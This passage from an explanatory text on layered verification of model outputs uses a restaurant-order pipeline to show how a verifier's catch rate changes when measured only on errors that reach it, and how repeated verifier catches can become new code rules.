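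It also helps to measure each layer on the outputs that reach it. Suppose the restaurant's verifier, tested alone, would catch 90% of the 80 wrong orders that the schema check and the code rules already catch. Its catch rate over all 200 wrong orders would be 75%, but in the pipeline it would catch only 65% of the 120 that reach it.

Errors that the verifier catches can also lead to new code rules. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the only correction that came from a model was to an answer that was only a placeholder. They then wrote a three-line code rule for it. If the restaurant's verifier keeps catching orders with more additions than bowls, and the kitchen never allows that, a programmer can write a code rule for that too.
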